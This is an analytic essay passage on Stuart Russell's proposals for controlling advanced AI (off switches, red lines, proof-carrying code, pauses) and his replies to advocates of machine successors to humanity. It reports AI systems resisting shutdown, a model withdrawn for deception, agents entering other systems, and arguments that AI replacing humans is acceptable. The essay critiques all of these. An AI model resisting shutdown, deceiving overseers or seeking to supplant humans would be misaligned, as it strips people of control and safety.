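The duty to terminate makes Turing's off switch a legal requirement, and Russell's coffee robot shows its weakness. A company can demonstrate that the switch works on a system that is not trying to prevent its use, but this is little evidence that it would work on a more capable system with a reason to prevent it. Withdrawal from the market is also limited, because it comes after the harm. It would have given regulators a basis for acting in 2026, when companies disclosed that their agents had entered other organisations' systems, but nobody could recall a machine that had really escaped human control.

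People who ignore the law are a further problem. In 2022 Russell was pessimistic about enforcement. He imagined a "Dr. Evil" who deploys a dangerous system on purpose, and noted society's poor record against malicious software. At the Senate Judiciary Committee hearing recorded in *Oversight of A.I.* (2024), he gave an example of a law that already fails. He estimated that companies commit hundreds of billions of federal crimes a year by making automated calls to people who have registered not to receive them.

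By 2023 Russell had a possible solution, which was to build enforcement into hardware. Anyone can copy software, but only a few producers make the most advanced chips, in factories that cost tens of billions of dollars. He suggested that computers should check every program before running it. At first they could check for the digital signature of an authorised developer. Eventually each program would come with a mathematical proof that it had the required safety properties, a technique called proof-carrying code. Finding such a proof may be very hard, but a chip can check a finished one quickly, just as it is easier to check a completed sudoku than to solve one. If software companies released new versions only for computers that make these checks, users would have a reason to switch to them.

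The scheme would reach people whom a licensing authority could not, but it would work only for properties that can be stated precisely and proved. A programmer can define what it means for a program to copy itself, and might prevent it by restricting what the program can access. Defining "helping a terrorist" mathematically is much harder, and so is proving that a network with hundreds of billions of adjustable numbers will never do it. Existing chips would also keep working without the check for years. Russell acknowledged that the change would be "a huge lift" for governments, industry and users.

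### Proof before release

Russell returned to the Senate in December 2023 for a forum on doomsday scenarios. In *Written Statement of Stuart Russell*, Russell (2023) focused on one of the many principles he had mentioned in July: developers should have to show regulators that a system is safe before they release it. Since "safe" is too vague to prove, they would at least have to prove that the system will not cross certain "red lines". Most of these were behaviours, such as self-replication and breaking into computers, for which he had earlier demanded that systems be withdrawn. He added the disclosure of classified information. He also went further on open-source models, which anyone can download and modify. Every copy would have to register itself and contain code that let a regulator terminate it, whereas in July he had made the provider responsible for termination.

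Requiring proof is much stricter than requiring withdrawal, which lets a company release a system it does not understand and hope that nothing goes wrong. Russell believes that nobody understands how large language models work internally. Taken literally, his proof requirement would have kept every such model of the time off the market, because no developer could prove that its model would never defame anyone. Russell seems willing to accept that result. In July he had written of providers who could not meet the safety criteria, "If that's not possible, so be it", and had told the senators that difficulty was "no excuse".

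Russell acknowledges that the red lines would not guarantee safety. A system could stay within all of them and still pursue an objective that was bad for people. He expects the main long-term benefit to be indirect, since companies that need proofs will have to pay for research into making their systems predictable.

### From a rejected ban to a conditional halt

In practice, requiring a proof that nobody can provide stops the activity. *Human Compatible* had treated a ban on general-purpose AI as unworkable, but by 2023 Russell was more willing to call for a halt. That March he signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. In May he told *The Times*, on the question of keeping power forever, "If you don't have an answer, then stop doing the research", as reported in *AI pioneer warns UK is failing to protect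 against 'existential threat'* (Freeman, 2023). He reasoned that people who do not control their civilisation have no say in whether they continue to exist.

In October 2025 he backed the Statement on Superintelligence, organised by the Future of Life Institute. The statement calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely and controllably, and strong public support. Russell said that this was not a ban in the usual sense, but a requirement for adequate safety measures. His description is fair about the purpose, though development would still be prohibited until both conditions were met. The requirement for public support also goes beyond his earlier technical demands, because the public could refuse such a machine even if experts agreed that they could control it.

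These positions all require people to know how to keep control before going further, but they differ in what must stop until then. In May 2023 it was research, at the Senate forum it was release, and in the 2025 statement it was development. A rule that covers only release would let a company build and run a dangerous machine in its own laboratory, where a machine like the coffee robot could still resist being switched off. Russell's hardware proposal would fill that gap, since the chips would check a program wherever it ran.

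By October 2026 he was again emphasising approval before release. The Information's *Aligning AI With Human Goals Might Be Impossible* reports his reaction after OpenAI scrapped a model it had planned to release as GPT-6.1 Astra, because tests showed that it was deceptive and otherwise misaligned. "I think it's about time," he said. According to InternetUA's *Повністю узгодити ШІ з людськими інтересами неможливо* (2026), a Ukrainian account of the interview, he criticised a proposal by Anthropic's leadership to slow AI development. He wanted governments to certify models before they reach the market, as they do with passenger aircraft. This is consistent with his position since 2023. Slower development gives researchers more time, but it doesn't require anyone to show that a machine is under control before releasing it.

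### Would rules fail, or give rivals the lead?

Some commentators told Russell that AI was impossible to regulate, or that it was too late to try. He replied that governments regulate nuclear power, aviation, medicines and sandwiches, and that food safety experts had assured him there were far more rules about sandwiches than about AI. These examples show that governments routinely regulate whole industries. But inspectors know what makes a sandwich dangerous, whereas Russell had conceded that nobody could yet define which AI systems threaten human survival, a difficulty his red lines are meant to avoid.

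According to Russell, AI companies argue that they cannot make confident statements about the safety of their systems, so a law requiring such statements would hand the world to China. In his 2024 talk he replied with a parable in which the aviation industry gives up on aeroplanes and breeds larger and larger birds instead. The regulator refuses to certify the birds because in tests they eat the passengers or drop them in the ocean, and the breeders respond by lobbying to abolish the regulations. Russell argues that the companies chose a technology about which nobody can make confident statements, so the resulting problem is theirs, "not the human race's problem".

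That is a good answer to a company that wants an exemption, but it is less useful to a government that expects a rival to keep building AI that has not been shown to be safe. To address that concern, Russell told the Senate that every state has a clear interest in AI systems remaining "safe and entirely under human control", and that agreement should therefore be possible, as it was on nuclear safety and on CFCs, the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer. In the Reith Lectures he had also rejected the idea of an arms race, comparing general-purpose AI to a digital newspaper. One reader's copy does not prevent anyone else from having one, and a reader gains little from owning more copies than others.

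The newspaper comparison works for peaceful uses of AI, where one country's better medicine does not make another's worse, but not for weapons or any other use whose value lies in being ahead. States that share an interest in control may also fail to cooperate, because each might prefer that the others stop while it continues. Agreement on CFCs was easier because manufacturers could develop substitutes. Russell has suggested a similar substitute for AI, systems he calls formal oracles. They would only choose the next valid step in a mathematical or logical argument, so they could show people what follows from given information but could not lie. He thinks they would be reasonably easy to prove safe and could still be enormously valuable. If he is right, a state would lose less by giving up more dangerous systems, though it would still need to know whether its rivals had given them up too.

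### "Obviously, we can't"

In 2024 Russell answered the question he had put to the Senate: "Obviously, we can't." So he recast it as a design problem. In 2026 he added that perfect alignment is unattainable. He said he had first used the term "value alignment" in 2014 and now regretted it.

In his remark about alignment, Russell was restating his objection to the belief that the only solution is a machine that knows exactly what people want, which engineers could align once and then leave to run. His second principle has always assumed that the machine lacks this knowledge. If perfect alignment were possible, people could safely use the standard model, and a machine would not have to keep checking with them or let them switch it off.

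Russell's 2024 remarks change his argument more, partly by addressing where the machines come from. He said that people who talk about "making AI safe" treat AI like an alien spaceship that has landed on Earth, when in fact engineers choose what to build. People could not keep power over a superior machine that arrived with its own objectives, but they might never have to face one.

However, the new question is whether people would be happy with the result, which is a weaker requirement than power as Russell defined it in 2022. If an assistance game worked, people would get what they wanted because the machine had no competing objective. But getting it could still depend on the machine's objectives, and if an error or sabotage changed those, people might be unable to resist. Russell keeps one element of power, since he calls the ability to turn the machine off the core of the control problem.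 But the switch would work on a much more capable machine only if the machine accepted its use.

Russell still demands that control be permanent, which makes the comparison with aircraft less reassuring. Passengers accept a small risk of a crash because investigators can find the cause and fix it. A permanent loss of control could not be corrected, and small risks add up. If the chance of losing control were one in a thousand each year, the chance of keeping it would be about 90 per cent over a century but only 37 per cent over a thousand years. To keep power forever, people would have to keep reducing the yearly risk towards zero, even as the machines became more capable.

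## Russell's answer to people who would welcome machine successors

Russell's demand for permanent control assumes that people ought to stay in charge. A small number of AI researchers and executives hold the successor view, that it would be acceptable or good for machines to replace humans as the leading form of intelligence. If they are right, losing control would not necessarily be a disaster.

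### The case for successors

One version of the view appeals to evolution. The roboticist Hans Moravec, whom Russell quotes in *Human Compatible*, expected cyberspace to be "teeming with unhuman superminds" whose affairs would be as remote from human concerns as ours are from those of bacteria. Larry Page, a founder of Google, reportedly thought it would be wrong to restrain digital minds and that people should let the best minds win. A 2025 Wall Street Journal essay, excerpted in Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'*, retells a conversation from Max Tegmark's book *Life 3.0* in which Page called digital life "the natural and desirable next step" in cosmic evolution.

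Evolution can't support that conclusion by itself, since it also produced parasites, so the view also needs a claim about fairness. According to the essay, its supporters think that consciousness can arise in silicon as well as in living tissue, and that human consciousness is worth no more than digital consciousness. Favouring humans would then be unjust. Jaron Lanier, a computer scientist and pioneer of virtual reality, told the Journal that he often hears this view at AI researchers' dinners and parties, where some people treat loyalty to humans as a "reprehensible mind virus".

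The philosopher Derek Shiller argued in 2017 that if people could design artificial beings with better lives than humans have, this would be a reason to let those beings replace humanity. He reasoned that people have a strong moral reason to give future generations a much better world if doing so takes only a small sacrifice. Nobody would have to be killed, because the last human generation could have no children.

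Richard Sutton compares AIs to children. He told the Journal that parents would not want a button to turn off a child who does the wrong thing. The interviewer asked whether he would be at peace with AIs wiping out humanity. Sutton said he didn't think there was "anything sacred about human DNA". He said that if people were holding the universe back from being the best it could be, he thought "it would be OK".

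### Is succession inevitable?

In September 2025 Sutton gave a fuller argument to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *Richard Sutton*. It has four steps:

1. No government or organisation speaks for humanity as a whole, and people do not agree on how to run the world.
2. Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works.
3. They will not stop at the human level, and will reach superintelligence.
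4. Over time, the most intelligent things around will inevitably gain resources and power.

Sutton concludes that AI, or humans augmented by AI, will succeed present-day humanity. He accepts that this could go well or badly, but encourages people to think positively about it. In his view, living things copy themselves without understanding how they work, whereas designed minds will be able to design other minds. He ranks this change with the formation of stars and the origin of life.

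Russell shares much of Sutton's reasoning. He accepts the second and third steps because he too refuses to bet against human ingenuity, and the fourth is close to the premise of his gorilla problem. The first step resembles Russell's earlier reasons for thinking that a ban on AI would fail.

Russell and Sutton disagree about whose purposes the machines' power would serve. A machine built to Russell's design could run most of the world's factories and still act only on what people want. Sutton's fourth step would then be true, but machines would not have succeeded humanity. However, Russell needs every sufficiently powerful machine to be built this way, and Sutton's first step is a good reason to doubt that everyone will cooperate. Scientists have shown restraint without a world government. Russell mentions the 1975 Asilomar conference, which led to a moratorium on the genetic modification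 of humans, but nobody expected that technology to be worth quadrillions of dollars, so there was less incentive to pursue it.

Succession might be bad even if it were inevitable. Death is inevitable, and people still treat disease. Patel accepted all four steps, but replied that he would want to know what kind of change was coming before he welcomed it, since the Bolshevik Revolution was also a change. He also wouldn't hand power to a future generation of Nazis just because they were human. Sutton answered that he thinks the present state of the world is "pretty bad", so he is open to change. His dissatisfaction is a reason to want something better, but it doesn't show that machines would provide it.

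### What Russell has said in reply

*Human Compatible* lists four possible responses to the prospect of superintelligent machines: retreat from AI research, deny the risk, reduce it through better design, or resign ourselves to leaving the future to the machines. Russell thinks resignation is probably the worst. He replies briefly to Moravec that value, for humans, depends mainly on conscious human experience. If there are no humans, and no other conscious beings whose experience matters to us, then "there is nothing of value occurring". Later, while discussing the ethics of self-driving cars, he writes that "the survival of the human race is not a moral dilemma", because a moral dilemma has good arguments on both sides.

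In July 2024, Russell told an AI safety meeting that some people would like to get rid of human beings altogether and leave the planet to intelligent machines. He answered them briefly, saying "I disagree, we could take a vote on that," and then turned to the need for provable safety.

In a less directly relevant remark, Russell said in his 2023 Senate testimony that a language model might appropriately pursue human-like goals on behalf of people, "but not on its own behalf". He thought almost any personal goal, such as finding a marriage partner or becoming rich and powerful, would cause problems in a machine. A machine successor in Moravec's sense would have its own goals, so this rule would exclude it. But Russell offered the rule as a safety measure, and did not argue that a machine could never have a right to its own goals.

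Russell gives more space to people who hope to avoid the choice by merging with machines. The futurist Ray Kurzweil expects human thinking to become mostly non-biological by the late 2030s or the 2040s. Elon Musk sees merging as self-defence, since people who don't merge might end up like house cats. Russell acknowledges that it is hard to connect and power a device inside the brain, and that almost nobody knows how the brain carries out its higher functions. But implants are getting smaller, and the brain adapts to them remarkably well. People learn to hear through a cochlear implant, for example, even though nobody has fully worked out the code the brain uses. Russell objects to the need for merging, because if people must have brain surgery just to survive their own technology, "perhaps we've made a mistake somewhere along the line".

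That is a fair reply to Musk, who thinks people may have no choice but to merge with machines. It is weaker against Kurzweil, who wants to merge anyway. Merging also might not solve the problem of control. Kurzweil expects the non-biological part of a merged mind to become so capable that it can simulate and fully understand the biological part, so the person would have to control a far more intelligent system inside their own head.

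Russell dismisses another possible successor, an enhanced electronic copy of a human brain, as obviously a bad idea because people would not understand how it worked. His objection is again about control, though someone looking for worthy heirs might think a copied human mind was the best candidate.

The following arguments from consent, worthiness and consciousness are reconstructions. They build on things Russell has said but go further than his direct replies.

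### Consent

Russell's remark about a vote suggests that replacing humanity without asking people would be illegitimate, however good the successors were. A few researchers and executives would be making an irreversible decision for eight billion others. Lanier thinks that few people hold the successor view, but that those who do are "positioned in stations of great influence". Russell would probably win such a vote, although he cited no poll and Lanier was describing conversations among AI researchers.

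Sutton partly agrees about consent, and told Patel that change should be voluntary. That is hard to reconcile with his claim that succession is inevitable, because people cannot meaningfully consent to something they have no power to refuse. He also pointed out that most people already have little influence over who controls nuclear weapons or nation states, but that is no reason to give them even less influence over whether humanity continues.

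The best rejoinder is that a vote can settle who may decide without settling what is best. A majority can be wrong, and it is unclear who should be in the electorate. Russell starts from the idea that a machine should treat everyone's preferences equally, but people not yet born, who he recognises may be vast in number, could not vote. A narrow majority in favour of replacement would also have no obvious right to overrule the minority who wanted humanity to go on. Consent therefore seems necessary for replacement to be legitimate, but not sufficient to make it good.

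Machines could also influence the result of a vote on succession. Russell imagines a machine that has to reduce energy use and does it by persuading people to have fewer children, until there are none. Each couple would have made its own choice, and extinction would not have been the machine's objective. In 2023 Russell warned the Senate that chatbots talking to hundreds of millions of people a day could have a large and unpredictable effect on public opinion. The vote would therefore mean more if people held it before they came to rely on machines for advice.

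### Would the successors be worthy heirs?

Page's appeal to the best minds works only if "best" means more than "most capable". Some people expect a sufficiently intelligent machine to develop the right goals by itself, because they believe that more intelligent people tend to be more altruistic. Russell suggests that this belief may have something to do with how its supporters see themselves. He agrees with the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose orthogonality thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. In his 2019 article, Russell gives the example that making a self-driving car a better driver will not make it refuse to go to addresses divisible by 17.

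If intelligence does not bring good goals, it matters which machines would take over. On Russell's account, they would probably be machines whose makers gave them the wrong objective, or machines that picked up goals by imitating people. A machine that seized power to calculate more digits of pi would have won Page's contest, but few people would consider it a worthy successor. The contest would favor any trait that helps a machine win, possibly including deception.

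A defender of successors could reply that humans got their own drives from natural selection, which doesn't select for worthiness either. Goals that machines learn by imitating humans may even help the defender's case. Russell calls the wish to marry someone deviant in a machine, but a defender might see it as a trait inherited from humans. A better reason for doubt is the point in Russell's testimony that a model's acquired goals need not be consistent. It might try to convince one user that global warming is a serious threat and another that it is a hoax, so it is hard to see what values such a machine would carry into the future.

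Sutton does not expect language models to be the successors. He told Patel that they have no real goals, and he puts his hopes in machines that learn from experience, for which the right action is the one that brings reward. These machines would avoid the problem of imitated goals, but they would still face the King Midas problem because someone would have to choose the reward.

Supporters could instead try to design worthy heirs deliberately, as Shiller's argument requires. People would have to decide which values the machines should have, check that the machines had them and correct any mistakes before handing over power. They would therefore need to keep control during the most dangerous period, so they could not follow Page's advice to release digital minds from control. Russell also complains that the makers of current systems do not understand them, which conflicts with Sutton's claim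 that designed intelligence is intelligence we understand. Even a good heir might change later. Sutton himself worries that digital minds could absorb information containing "hidden goals" that would warp them.

People who want worthy machine successors have good reason to accept most of Russell's conditions for now. They would still disagree with him about whether human control should last forever.

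### Would anyone be conscious?

Russell's reply to Moravec implies that a world of unconscious machines would have no value, however much they achieved. This objection to replacement depends on whether the machines would be conscious, which nobody knows. In a footnote to his Senate testimony, Russell says that AI research offers little insight into sentience. His warning about control is unaffected, because it doesn't depend on machine consciousness.

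Uncertainty about whether machines would be conscious does not by itself refute the case for replacing humanity. For example, if human civilisation has a value of 1, a civilisation of conscious machines would have a value of 10, and one of unconscious machines would have a value of 0, then a one-half chance of consciousness gives immediate replacement an expected value of 5, compared with 1 for keeping humanity.

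Waiting may be better still. If people could first find out whether the machines were conscious, and the delay reduced the machines' value by 1 per cent, waiting would be worth 0.5 × 9.9 + 0.5 × 1 = 5.45, because people would hand over only to conscious machines and otherwise carry on as before. But this requires a reliable test for consciousness, which might never exist. The result also depends on the size of the supposed gain. If the machine civilisation were worth 1,000, the loss from the same delay would outweigh the benefit, and someone who trusted the calculation would want to go ahead immediately. Most people would probably take that as a reason to distrust the calculation, since following it would mean risking all of humanity on a 50 per cent chance that the machines were conscious.

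### Is it unfair to put humans first?

Supporters of machine successors can object that Russell assumes what he needs to prove. His machines would aim only to satisfy human preferences, and he sees no way to avoid choosing a beneficiary. He writes that such machines would be good for humans and not for, say, cockroaches. Page could ask why the beneficiaries should be humans.

Russell would answer that there is no neutral standard to appeal to. He follows the philosopher David Hume, who argued that nobody can derive what ought to happen from facts about the world. A planet covered in paperclips would be paradise for an iron-eating bacterium, and Russell asks who is to say the bacterium is wrong if human preferences don't matter. The same point applies to Sutton's claim to take the point of view of the universe. Sutton himself is judging which of its inhabitants are interesting, and Russell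 could treat that judgement as one human preference among billions.

This is a good reply to anyone who claims to argue from the universe's point of view, but it also limits the case Russell can make for putting humanity first. If there is no standard beyond preferences, a machine with preferences of its own would have as much reason to put itself first as people do.

But human preferences need not be selfish. They already include some concern for animals, and Russell says that if people come to give animals much more weight, the machines will adapt. He thinks it would be hard to defend building machines that give animals more weight than humans do. People could extend their concern to conscious machines in the same way. But animals and machines would count only as much as people cared about them, and people may care less than they should.

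If machines can suffer or have interests, permanent control could wrong them. Like Russell's gorillas, they would have a future that depended on what a more powerful species chose to allow. Sutton's comparison with children has some force here, because it would be terrible for a parent to keep an off switch for a grown-up child. Russell reverses the comparison at the end of his book, where he asks whether people will become like children in the care of far superior machines. He doubts it, partly because children cannot switch their parents off.

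Control has one advantage over replacement, because people who stayed in charge could give machines more freedom if they learned that the machines were conscious, whereas human extinction could not be undone. But Russell wants people to keep the final say forever, so even a well-treated machine would depend on their continued goodwill. If engineers could tell which machines have no welfare to harm, they could avoid wronging machines by building only those.
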